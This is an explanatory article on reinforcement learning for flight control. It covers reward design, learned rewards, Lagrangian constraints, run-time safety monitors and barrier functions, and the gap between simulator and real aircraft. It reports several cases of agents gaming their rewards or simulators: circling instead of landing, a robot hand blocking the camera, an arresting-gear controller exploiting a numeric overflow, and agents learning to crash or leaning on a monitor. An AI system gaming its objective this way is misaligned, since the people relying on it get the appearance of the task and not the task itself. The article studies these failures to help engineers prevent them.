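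The researchers traced many of the mistakes to experts judging how good each state and action was, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives the example aircraft 0.5 points per step for being lined up near the runway and 1 point for landing. Landing correctly earns more than one step of being lined up, but ten seconds on the final approach earn 125 points before discounting. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore break off each approach just before touchdown and fly another one.

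### Learning the reward from people

An agent could infer what people want from how they fly, instead of relying on a reward they might write badly. Takase recorded ten demonstrations by a human expert in a flight simulator. The expert had to lower the nose of a large transport aircraft from 7.7 to 5 degrees in turbulence, using only the elevator.

In one of Takase's methods, *generative adversarial imitation learning*, a second network estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the policy and not the expert. The policy's reward is −log D, which is 0.1 when D is 0.9 and 2.3 when D is 0.1, so the policy learns to fly in a way that the second network can't distinguish from the expert's. A related method also recovers a reward function that the designers can inspect. In Takase's experiment, that function was highest for pitch angles of 5 to 6 degrees and slow rotation, which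 fits the task.

The results depended on what the policy could observe. With only the target pitch, the actual pitch and the pitch rate, both methods came close to the expert. When Takase added vertical acceleration, the first method still scored about as well as the expert, but its elevator commands became jerky, probably because turbulence affects the acceleration. Takase would reject such flying on safety grounds despite the good score. With all nine measurements, the policy held the elevator at roughly the expert's average position.

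The reward −log D is also positive at every step, so an agent trained on it can collect more reward by prolonging an episode and might put off a landing that ends it. The data are limited too, because a pilot who never gets close to a stall doesn't demonstrate how to recover from one.

*Inverse Reward Design* offers a compromise between writing a reward and inferring one. Its agent treats the written formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in the conditions they had in mind. In unfamiliar conditions, the agent should be uncertain about the goal instead of relying on the formula.

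Another approach is to show people pairs of short recordings and ask which they prefer. A network then learns a reward that gives the preferred recording the higher total. People can often recognise good flying even if they can't write a formula for it, but they can judge only what they see. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and so scored well on the learned reward without grasping it. Someone judging an aircraft from video could similarly miss the load on its wings.

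A learned reward can also be accurate on its test data and still produce a bad policy. In *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) attribute this mainly to the way training changes which situations the agent encounters. A reward model may score ordinary flights correctly, but the agent searches for high scores and can end up in situations where the model is wrong. They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but for an aircraft it would be hard to know whether the error is low enough in unrecorded manoeuvres.

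Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards only to train a policy in a safe setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

### Rewards written by language models

Eureka (2023) and its successor DrEureka (2024) automate the trial and error of reward design. A language model writes several versions of the reward as program code, the system trains a policy with each, and the model revises the code based on the results. DrEureka also uses the model to set how widely to vary the simulator's physics, so that the policy works on a real robot.

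This saves labour, but people still have to define the measure of success used to choose between versions. If that measure is the share of approaches that end on the runway, a reward that produces hard landings can be chosen. The search can also overfit. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually fix the reward first and then adjust the network and other settings, and they suggest that choosing both together may work better.

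## Penalties, constraints and independent safety monitors

To keep the example aircraft above a minimum height, designers can subtract points for flying too low, make the limit a condition that training has to satisfy, or install a separate system that overrides the policy in flight. The choice determines how much the aircraft's safety depends on getting the reward right.

### The price of a crash

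A crash penalty sets an exchange rate between risk and reward. Suppose a risky manoeuvre gains 0.5 points if it succeeds, and a crash costs 10. If the probability of a crash is p, the average gain is

0.5·(1 − p) − 10·p

This is positive for any p below 0.5/10.5, or 4.8 per cent. An agent that maximises its return will therefore fly the manoeuvre even if it crashes one time in 25.

To make the agent avoid any crash risk above one in a billion, roughly the limit that certification sets for airliner systems, the designers would need a crash penalty of about 500 million points. A penalty that large causes problems in training. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are 32 apart near 500 million, so rounding erases a ten-point improvement in flying before a crash. Dividing every reward by 500 million doesn't help much, because the crash penalty is still far larger than the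 other rewards. If the value function's estimate of the penalty is off by 0.01 per cent, the error is 50,000 points, as much as the aircraft earns in half an hour of perfect flight at one point per step.

The penalty also doesn't teach the agent to avoid risks it never meets in training. Marquis and colleagues' 182 hours of training would make about 11,000 one-minute episodes. A policy that crashes once in a million episodes has about a 1 per cent chance of crashing in that time, and the size of the penalty makes no difference unless it crashes.

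### The same test on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of calculation in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to check the rewards in published research on self-driving cars. For each reward, they calculated the return for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. They then found the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

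In one paper, a car has to cross an intersection. By their estimates, it scores 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. The scores balance when

0.8·(1 − p) − 10.1·p = −1

which gives p = 16.5 per cent. The best policy would drive even if it crashed in one crossing out of seven.

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. They could compare the scores for crashing halfway and staying parked in nine of the ten, and crashing scored higher in seven. One of these rewards gives a point for every metre travelled and subtracts 0.00002 points for a fully destructive collision. A car that drives 500 metres and crashes scores 501, and a parked car scores 0. Leaving the lane subtracts 2 points, 100,000 times as much as the collision.

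The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but they ranked driving above parking as long as the car averaged more than 0.11 kilometres per crash for one and 1.02 for the other. Even the stricter reward would rank driving above parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers, and they ignored discounting. One of the seven rewards also comes from a racing game, where a crash matters less, but no plausible change in these assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

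One argument for lenient penalties is that, under a realistic collision penalty, an untrained driving agent may learn not to drive at all, just as the example aircraft may learn to avoid the runway. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. These remedies address the problem of early training, but not crashes too rare to appear in training.

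### A limit stated apart from the reward

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds two things to the ordinary kind: a cost c(s, a), which the agent incurs for unsafe behaviour, and a limit d. The agent must

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π and J_c is its expected total cost, usually discounted like the rewards. For the example aircraft, the cost could be 1 for each step below the height floor. Without discounting, d = 2.5 then allows an average of 2.5 steps, or a tenth of a second, below the floor per flight.

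The designers no longer have to decide how many points a dip below the floor is worth. They state a limit in seconds, and training finds the price. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the *Lagrangian method* as the most common way of doing this. It turns the constrained problem into a contest:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_r(π) + λ·(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the maximising side can make the result arbitrarily bad by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the best λ is zero or the bracket is zero, and only the return counts. In practice, training alternates between the two sides:

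1. The agent flies a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm improves the policy as usual, with r − λ·c in place of the reward r.
3. It estimates the average cost per episode and changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.
4. The agent flies the next batch with the new policy.

If η is 0.01 and the aircraft averages 12.5 steps per flight below the floor, the multiplier rises by 0.01·(12.5 − 2.5) = 0.1. This adds 0.1 points to the penalty for each further step below the floor. The penalty falls again once the average drops below 2.5 steps.

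This works well for limits that an aircraft may occasionally exceed, such as those on wear. Smoothness penalties, such as those Mysore and colleagues used, need a weight, which designers usually find by trial and error. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) limits the change between successive commands based on how fast the actuators can move, and its algorithm adjusts the weight until the policy meets that limit.

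### Unstable prices

The multiplier adds up past violations, like the integral term of a PID controller, and overshoots for the same reason. It keeps rising while the policy is still learning to respond, which makes the policy too cautious, and then it falls too far. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) lists overshoot and oscillation among the known problems of the method.

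One remedy is to control the multiplier with a full PID law. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique that estimates disturbances and cancels them. On simulated cars that learn with PPO, these were the violation rates during training:

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
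| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |

ADRC is clearly the best of the three, but it still breaks its limit in up to half of the cases, so it is usable only in a simulator.

The multiplier in a Lagrangian method cannot settle if no policy can meet the limit. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied two Lagrangian algorithms to heating a building, with a limit of zero on discomfort. Some episodes began with the building already too hot or too cold, so no policy could reach zero, and in all ten runs the multiplier rose to its ceiling of 100. The method then acted as an ordinary penalty with a very large weight. An autopilot would have the same problem if some training flights started below the floor. A limit above zero would let the multiplier settle, but it would also allow some time below the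 floor.

### Why an average doesn't protect each flight

A policy could stay above the floor in 999 flights out of 1,000, spend 100 seconds below it in the other, and still meet the limit, because its average would be exactly the allowed 2.5 steps per flight. The limit also does not restrict how far below the floor the aircraft goes. If hitting the ground ends the episode, a crash stops the count of steps below the floor.

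Discounting weakens the limit further, because steps below the floor count for less the later they come. The average is also taken over simulated training flights, so it applies to real flights only to the extent that the simulator matches them. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* replaces the usual sum with a smooth approximation of the worst moment in each flight, which suits obstacle avoidance better because a single bad moment can be a collision. But the policy still learns to respect the limit through training, and if it learned badly, nothing stops it from violating the limit in flight.

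Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, tested these methods on a simulated 7 kg aircraft much like the example. It had to follow waypoints at 15 to 20 m/s while staying above 400 metres and within its speed and pitch limits. They trained it with five learning methods, one that ignored safety and four that tried to reduce violations. Each had at least 10,000 training episodes with an unsafe moment. The Lagrangian method and the related constrained policy optimisation nearly eliminated violations only near the end of training, and neither learned to follow the waypoints. Squires and colleagues had deliberately placed some waypoints where the aircraft could not reach them within its limits, which made breaking the limits more rewarding than it might otherwise be.

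In their second task, motorway driving, some of the methods with a cost limit learned to crash, because a crash incurred a cost of 1 and ended the episode before further costs could build up. A separate cost function can therefore have the same fault as a badly written reward.

### Acting twelve metres early

A *safety monitor* checks each command before it reaches the servos and replaces it if the aircraft would otherwise break a limit. The monitor doesn't rely on what the policy has learned.

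The difficulty is that the monitor has to act before the limit. Suppose the example aircraft is descending at 10 m/s, and the monitor can pull it up with a vertical acceleration of 5 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 2 seconds and

v² / (2a) = 10² / (2·5) = 10 metres

If the command takes 0.2 seconds to have an effect, the aircraft falls another 2 metres before then, so the monitor must act 12 metres above the floor. At 11 metres, no command can keep the aircraft above the floor. A monitor that checks 25 times a second needs another 0.4 metres for the descent between checks.

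The states from which the aircraft can always avoid breaking the limit form the *safe set*, and much of the work in building a monitor goes into finding it. Engineers call systems that keep a controller inside such a set *run-time assurance*. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes monitors that use a formula for the safe set from monitors that simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check whether it would succeed. The formula is faster to evaluate, but one that isn't needlessly strict can be hard to find.

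The simplest monitor is a switch, known as a *simplex* design. It passes on the agent's commands until the aircraft reaches the 12-metre mark, when a backup controller takes over and pulls up.

### Barrier functions and shields

A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the height floor, let z be the height above the floor that the aircraft will have in 0.2 seconds, when a new command takes effect, and v its descent rate at that moment. Then

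h = z − v² / (2·5)

is the height left over after a full pull-up. Being positive is not enough. The monitor also requires that h shrink by no more than a fixed fraction κ in each step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(now)

A value that starts above zero and loses at most 5 per cent per step never falls below zero. The condition is useful because a command that satisfies it always exists: during a full pull-up, the aircraft loses height exactly as fast as it reduces the height it needs, so h stays constant. With κ = 0.05 and a descent of 10 m/s, which lowers h by 0.4 metres per step, the monitor behaves like this:

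| Height above the floor now | h | Largest allowed fall in h | Weakest pull-up the monitor accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | 18 m | 0.9 m | None |
| 20 m | 8 m | 0.4 m | None |
| 16 m | 4 m | 0.2 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

The monitor selects the command closest to the agent's that meets the condition. At 16 metres it requires at least half of a full pull-up and leaves any stronger pull-up command unchanged. With κ = 1 it would intervene only at almost the last moment, like the simplex switch.

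Squires and colleagues reserve more height than this, 20 metres in the example instead of 10, because their function assumes that the aircraft keeps descending at its present rate throughout the pull-up. This wastes some airspace but makes the proof easier. They combine the function with similar ones for speed and pitch by taking the smallest value. This is valid only if a single command can satisfy all the conditions at once, which isn't guaranteed, because a pull-up that preserves height can slow the aircraft too much. Their backup manoeuvre levels the wings, pulls up and sets the thrust to hold the speed constant.

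In *Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2026) similarly merge limits on altitude, area, obstacles, roll angle, flight-path angle and airspeed into one barrier function. Their controller plans ahead instead of using a learned policy. It applies the barrier along the whole planned path, so it can turn away from an obstacle early rather than correcting at the last moment. They tested it in simulation with uncertain wind.

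*Shielding* usually starts from a simplified model with a finite number of states. The designers might divide heights and descent rates into boxes, calculate in advance which commands are safe in each box, and let the agent choose only among those. Because the same commands must be safe for every state in a box, the calculation has to assume the worst one. An aircraft 16 metres above the floor and descending at 8 m/s needs only 8 metres to recover, but if its box extends down to 12 metres and up to 10 m/s, the shield allows only an immediate pull-up. Smaller boxes reduce these unnecessary interventions, but many more boxes are needed.

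### Monitors on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has flown F-16s with a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It protects pilots who lose consciousness or lose track of where the ground is. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the recovery is about to become impossible and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

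At 5 g, supporting the aircraft's weight leaves about 4 g to change the direction of flight. A fighter descending at 100 m/s then needs around 130 metres to level off, by the formula for the height floor. If it is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, it needs another 100 metres. The system intervenes as late as it safely can, because pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a monitor that kept interrupting them.

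The X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental controllers, has *safety trips*, which disconnect the experimental controller when a quantity such as the load on the aircraft passes a preset limit. Control then returns to the standard flight controls and the pilots on board. In December 2022, AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests. A programme official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the design of the trip system was key to faster testing, because the team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours without running into safety or airworthiness problems. The official's assessment does not include figures on how often the trips disconnected an agent.

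The trips depend on someone being able to take over. The example aircraft has no pilot on board, so its monitor would have to hand control to a conventional autopilot such as ArduPlane.

### What a monitor doesn't cover

In Squires and colleagues' experiment, the monitor prevented every safety violation during training, while each method without a monitor had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes. The monitored agent still followed its waypoints about as well as the agent that ignored safety. This may suggest that when a monitor keeps the aircraft safe, the reward matters only for how well the aircraft does its job.

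But the monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote into it. A height floor doesn't prevent a stall, stop the elevator from shaking, or end the circling beside the runway. It would also prevent the example aircraft from landing. For the approach, the designers would have to replace the floor with something like the rule Hamilton and colleagues use for a simulated spacecraft docking, which lowers the permitted speed as the spacecraft nears its target. *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, Li and van Kampen, 2025) argues that predefined safety rules also restrict how far a shielded controller can adapt to the unexpected. A damaged aircraft, for example, may have no safe option that the rules allow.

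A monitor also depends on the accuracy of its model of the aircraft. If ice on the wings cuts the available pull-up from 5 to 4 m/s², the recovery takes 14.5 metres, so a monitor that acts 12 metres above the floor lets the aircraft drop 2.5 metres below it. Without ice, a command delay of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 lets it drop 2 metres below. Squires and colleagues' monitor did not have this problem, apparently because their simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations they had used to derive the barrier.

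Some monitors are themselves learned. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested two monitors that used networks trained to recognise the safe set of a simulated car. The first relied on the network's estimate of whether the present state was safe, and it let some violations through. The second simulated the backup manoeuvre to the end and passed the agent's command only if the car could still stop safely, and it had no violations. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup manoeuvre would have to end in something it can sustain, such as level flight or a circle over open ground.

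### Training with the monitor switched on

Monitors can also change what the agent learns. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, some with a monitor and some without, and then tested each agent with the monitor on and off. They also tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe learning methods and found that some had given the safe method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they removed these advantages.

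Some agents came to depend on the monitor. In one set-up for two-dimensional docking, agents trained with PPO and a monitor succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with the monitor on and 34 per cent with it off. In three-dimensional docking, agents that were also penalised for each intervention during training did equally well with the monitor on or off. Chance partly determined which agents became dependent, since results varied between agents with identical settings but different random seeds.

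With a simplex monitor that had a formula for the safe set, the two-dimensional docking agents did as follows:

| Training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Interventions per trial, monitor on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 |
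| Monitor, its commands recorded as the agent's own | 0% | 0% | 371 |

With a monitor in place, the penalty hardly affected the agents' success. But without the penalty, the monitor had to intervene in about 70 per cent of all steps, and when Hamilton and colleagues switched the monitor off, the agents broke the limits 155 times per trial. With the penalty, the agents docked more slowly and needed about one intervention.

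The agents in the last row failed completely. The training data recorded the monitor's safe commands as the agents' own, so the agents never learned what was wrong with the commands they had chosen, and the monitor controlled the aircraft at almost every step. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the constant corrections also kept these agents from exploring.

They conclude that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration, and that training was most reliable with a penalty for violations and no monitor. If the agent has to stay safe during training, they recommend a monitor together with a penalty for interventions. The results with soft actor-critic are less informative because hardly any of its agents learned to dock. The reward values came from earlier work with PPO, which may explain these failures.

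### The case for training with a monitor

Other researchers see more benefit in training with the monitor on. An agent trained without its monitor may keep commanding the same unsafe manoeuvre, so that at the edge of the safe set the monitor repeatedly pulls the aircraft up and the agent pushes it down again. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, report that adding a monitor only after training often makes a controller perform worse, and that agents do better if they can learn to account for it. Their experiments include flights with a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor.

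In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents chose each command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the monitor and its penalty from training shortened the average wait by 21 to 46 per cent on three simulated systems, and a quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target state. Because the experiment removed both at once, the penalty could account for some or all of the difference.

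Oh and colleagues prove that, with an ideal monitor, the best policy is as good as the best safe policy, and the agent needs no extra reward for safety. This monitor passes every command that keeps the system in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other command with a safe one. When it is treated as part of the environment, it makes every policy safe and does not change how already safe policies fly. In their car experiments, agents with monitors matched or beat those without them.

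This doesn't contradict Hamilton and colleagues, because the proof assumes that the monitor stays on, and an agent can depend on the monitor without a problem as long as it works. The proof also requires a perfect monitor, but the standard way of computing the largest safe set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and an aircraft has at least twelve for its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates.

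Squires and colleagues found that their agents learned to avoid interventions even without a penalty for them, and that the crudest version of the monitor, which always flew the full backup manoeuvre, intervened least often. A likely reason is that levelling the wings and pulling up takes the aircraft away from its next waypoint, so every intervention reduces the reward. In docking, by contrast, a spacecraft has to arrive slowly and may gain from a monitor that brakes for it. Designers could therefore expect a policy to depend less on a height-floor monitor than on a docking monitor, but they would still have to test the policy in simulation with the monitor off.

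How often a policy needs its monitor matters because the monitor can fail. Suppose a policy would break the floor once in 1,000 flights without a monitor, and the monitor fails to prevent this once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the aircraft breaks the floor once in a million flights. With the same monitor, a policy that needs intervention on every flight breaks it once in 1,000. However, the failures are unlikely to be fully independent if the monitor and the training simulator share a model of the aircraft, since an error in that model can cause the policy and the monitor to fail together.

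## Training in a simulator and the gap to the real aircraft

Designers train most learned flight controllers in simulators because an untrained policy crashes and training takes a long time. Lagos Suarez and colleagues trained each quadrotor policy for six million steps. At 25 steps a second, that would take about 67 hours in the air, or more than 130 flights on half-hour batteries.

Marquis and Farhood's training took about 24 seconds of computing per round on a university cluster. They adopted the training settings of Marquis and colleagues, whose rounds contain about 11 minutes of flight. Assuming rounds of the same length, simulation and learning together ran about 27 times faster than real time, and six million steps would take two and a half hours.

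### What a training simulator contains

At each step, the simulator takes the policy's commands, calculates how the aircraft moves over the next 0.04 seconds and returns a new observation. Any part of this calculation can be wrong.

The equations of motion treat the aircraft as a rigid body. Force divided by mass gives its acceleration, and turning moment divided by moment of inertia gives its rotational acceleration. These equations are reliable for a stiff airframe, but the numbers entered into them may be wrong. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives values for a palm-sized quadrotor with and without propeller guards. The guards raise its mass by 10 per cent, from 40 to 44 grams, but raise its moment of inertia in roll by 83 per cent because they sit far from the centre. Weighing the drone again would not reveal the change in its moment of inertia.

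Aerodynamic coefficients determine the forces and moments from the air. Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2021), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Pitch Control under Delay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula for the moment that pitches the nose up or down:

M = ½ · ρ · V² · S · c · C_M

C_M = C₀ + C_α · α + C_q · (c / 2V) · q + C_δ · δ

Here ρ is the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and c the wing's width from front to back. The coefficient C_M is the sum of a constant and the effects of the angle of attack α, the pitch rate q and the elevator deflection δ. The q term is the aircraft's natural damping. With the coefficients that Wada and colleagues measured, pitching at 57 degrees per second in a 20 m/s airflow produces an opposing moment as large as that of 37 degrees of elevator. If the simulator overstates this damping, the policy doesn't learn to stop a swing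 itself. The formula also assumes that each effect is proportional to its cause, which isn't true near a stall.

Even a carefully measured aircraft model contains errors. Bøhn and colleagues took their aerodynamic coefficients from wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations of the airflow. When they compared the model with 15 seconds of flight with rapidly moving control surfaces, they found significant discrepancies, especially in the pitching moment. They had also overestimated the propeller's torque on the airframe. Their policy had learned to counteract a torque that was much weaker on the real aircraft, so the aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. A new policy trained without propeller torque rolled the aircraft more evenly in a brief flight test.

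Motors and servos take time to respond to commands, which simulators usually model with a time constant, the time taken to complete 63 per cent of a commanded change. Gräfe and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds for their drone's motors. Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025), in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, use 0.15 seconds for a 5.5 kg drone. A single time constant does not account for loose linkages, friction or the loss of thrust as the battery drains.

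Delay is the time before any response begins, while measurements travel between computers and commands travel to the servos. Marquis and Farhood delay their simulated commands by up to one step, or 0.04 seconds. Designers can easily underestimate delay if they time only the electronics, because the mechanical parts also take time to start moving.

Sensor noise is random error added to the simulated measurements. Marquis and Farhood add typical errors of 2 m/s to the airspeed, 0.6 degrees to roll and pitch, and 3 centimetres to the horizontal position. Three centimetres is realistic for satellite positioning with a correction signal, but an ordinary receiver can be wrong by metres. Errors that change at every step partly cancel out over time but a slow drift doesn't, so Bøhn and colleagues used noise that also drifts. They also slightly varied the time between measurements.

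Simulated wind usually combines a steady wind with random gusts from the Dryden model, a standard statistical description of turbulence. Marquis and Farhood trained with steady winds of 3 to 5 m/s, and Bøhn and colleagues with steady winds of up to 15 m/s. A policy trained in either set-up would not learn about local effects such as the sinking air behind a row of trees at the end of a runway.

### The reality gap

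The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real aircraft that makes a trained policy fly worse in reality. It also affects controllers designed by hand, but training additionally favors any behavior that scores well in the simulator, including behavior that works only because the simulated physics is wrong.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, retells a well-known case from Robert Feldt's work in the 1990s. Feldt used evolutionary search, which tries many programs and repeatedly varies the best ones, to develop controllers for an arresting system. Such a system stops a landing aircraft with a cable. Programs scored higher for putting less force on the aircraft and its pilot, and some soon scored almost perfectly, even with heavy bombers, by braking with enormous force. The value for the force became too large for the memory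 reserved for it and wrapped round to zero, as a mileage counter does after its last number, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop.

Unlike reinforcement learning, evolutionary search judges whole programs and doesn't learn from individual steps. Both methods keep whatever scores well, so a reinforcement learning agent could have exploited the same fault if its trial actions had ever produced such forces. Most simulator errors are less extreme. For example, a simulated aircraft with too much damping or too little delay lets the policy make larger and faster corrections than the real one would tolerate.

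### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics between episodes, so that the policy has to work across a range of aircraft and conditions. Let ξ be the list of simulator parameters, such as the mass, the aerodynamic coefficients and the delay, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then looks for the network weights θ that maximise

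E_ξ∼p [ E[ G | π_θ, ξ ] ]

The inner average is the expected return on one simulated aircraft, averaged over gusts and the policy's random actions. The outer average is over all the simulated aircraft. A trick that works only with one wrong coefficient therefore adds little to the overall average, because the coefficient changes between episodes. However, randomisation would not have removed Feldt's numerical fault, because every version of the simulator would have contained it.

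Bøhn and colleagues chose a distribution for each parameter according to how uncertain they were about it. They gave wider ranges to coefficients from computed airflow than to those from the wind tunnel.

A policy with a memory of recent measurements and commands can partly infer which aircraft it is flying. If the last few elevator movements had less effect than usual, it can move the elevator further. The value function is needed only in training, so it can have even better information. Mandralis and colleagues gave their value function the strength and timing of random pushes on the drone, which the policy could not observe.

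### The price of caution

Randomisation tends to make a policy cautious, because a strong correction that suits one aircraft can destabilise another. In an idealised example, an autopilot sets the aircraft's pitch rate to k times its pitch error, but each command takes effect τ seconds after the measurement. The aircraft responds fastest without overshoot when k = 0.37/τ. Above k = 1.57/τ, it pitches up and down in growing swings.

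The table gives the time needed to remove 63 per cent of a sudden error:

| Controller designed for | Gain k | Real delay 40 ms | Real delay 200 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 ms | 9.2 per second | 0.11 s | Growing swings |
| 200 ms | 1.8 per second | 0.54 s | 0.57 s |

A fixed controller that has to cope with delays of both 40 ms and 200 ms needs a low gain, close to the one for 200 ms. If the real delay is 40 ms, the controller responds about five times more slowly than it could. A policy with memory might recognise the shorter delay and respond faster, but only if it learned to do so in training.

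Wada and colleagues observed both kinds of mismatch in a wind tunnel in 2021. They mounted half of a hobby aircraft on the tunnel wall so that it could only pitch, and controlled its elevator 20 times a second. They had trained 25 networks in simulation, five for each of five delays from 0 to 400 ms, and tested eight of them at wind speeds of 10 to 20 m/s.

Networks trained with short delays tended to make the aircraft swing, especially in faster air, where the elevator has more effect. Networks trained with long delays did not, but at low wind speeds they often stopped short of the target angle because their gentle elevator movements could not overcome friction in the mounting, which the training simulator left out. A flying aircraft has no such mounting, so the exact errors don't carry over to flight, but there is probably still a trade-off between tolerating delay and overcoming resistance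 that the simulator doesn't model.

The researchers had measured a communication delay that was most often about 15 ms, but from the pattern of swings they estimated a total delay, including the mechanical parts, of 200 to 300 ms. The training results were also a poor guide to which networks would fail, because networks trained with the same delay had similar learning curves, but in later simulations only some of them tolerated longer delays.

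### Measuring better or randomising more

A designer can narrow the reality gap by measuring the aircraft more accurately, or train a policy to tolerate the gap by varying the simulator more. Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022), in *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, compared the two approaches in the same wind-tunnel set-up. They trained one controller on a simple model without friction, a second on a more accurate model with friction, and a third on the simple model with its main coefficients varied by up to 40 per cent. All three trained with random delays of at least 100 ms.

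They then changed the aircraft without retraining the controllers. They added weights, doubled the area of the elevator, or fixed an aileron at 40 degrees, which pushed the nose down.

| Training | Original aircraft | Added weights | Larger elevator | Deflected aileron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model | Offset or swings | Offset and swings | Offset and swings | Offset |
| Model with friction | Good | Swings at 20 m/s | Swings at 20 m/s | Offset |
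| Simple model, randomised | Good, with more lag | Good | Good | Good |

Better measurement was enough for the aircraft that the researchers had measured, but only randomisation coped with all the changes. The randomised controller responded more slowly, lagging further behind its target angle than the one trained with friction. The researchers didn't train a controller with both friction and randomisation, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining them would have worked better.

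Wada and colleagues conclude that the controller can handle larger changes than it trained for, because some coefficients of the modified aircraft lay outside the training range. Their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. With the added weights, the elevator coefficient rose by 48 per cent, above the training limit of 40 per cent, but the moment of inertia also rose by 32 per cent. The aircraft's rotation depends on the ratio of the two, which rose by only 12 per cent. With the larger elevator, the coefficient rose by 41 per cent, just above the limit. The friction is better evidence, because the randomised controller coped with it after training in a simulator that had none.

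Gräfe and colleagues based their simulated drone on measurements of a real one. They recorded propeller speeds in flight with an infrared sensor, measured thrust with a scale and a rotating arm, and found the moments of inertia by matching simulated rotations to recorded ones. Given the same motor commands, the simulated drone moved like the real one for about 200 ms before their motions diverged. The position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large influence. The model leaves out air resistance and the way thrust changes as the drone moves, and they recommend it for speeds up to about 3 m/s.

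A model that predicts only 200 ms ahead can still be useful for training, because the prediction test was harder than flying. In the test, the simulator received one starting state and no corrections, so its errors accumulated. A policy in flight receives new measurements many times within 200 ms and can correct an error before it grows. Gräfe and colleagues report that policies trained with this model flew the real drone, including one that performed two backflips in a row with 1.8 metres of vertical movement.

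Measuring the aircraft and randomising the simulator's parameters work best together. Designers can use measurements to decide where to centre each parameter's range and how wide to make it, which limits how cautious randomisation makes the autopilot. Careful measurement may be worth more for a drone that always flies in the same configuration, but even perfect measurements soon become out of date for an aircraft that carries different loads or may get damaged.

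### From simulation to an airfield in Norway

Bøhn and colleagues took their attitude controller from simulation to outdoor flight on a 3.8 kg flying wing. They believe nobody had done this before with reinforcement learning on a fixed-wing aircraft.

In the first flights, the aircraft oscillated so badly, mainly in pitch, that the researchers had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. The simulator had shown no such oscillation. They suspected that the simulated aircraft had too much natural damping and cut its pitch damping to a tenth, but this helped only somewhat. They then took a policy trained with a 10 ms delay, their estimate for the real aircraft, and tested it in the simulator with longer delays, which produced oscillations like those in flight. A policy trained with a 100 ms delay flew almost without them.

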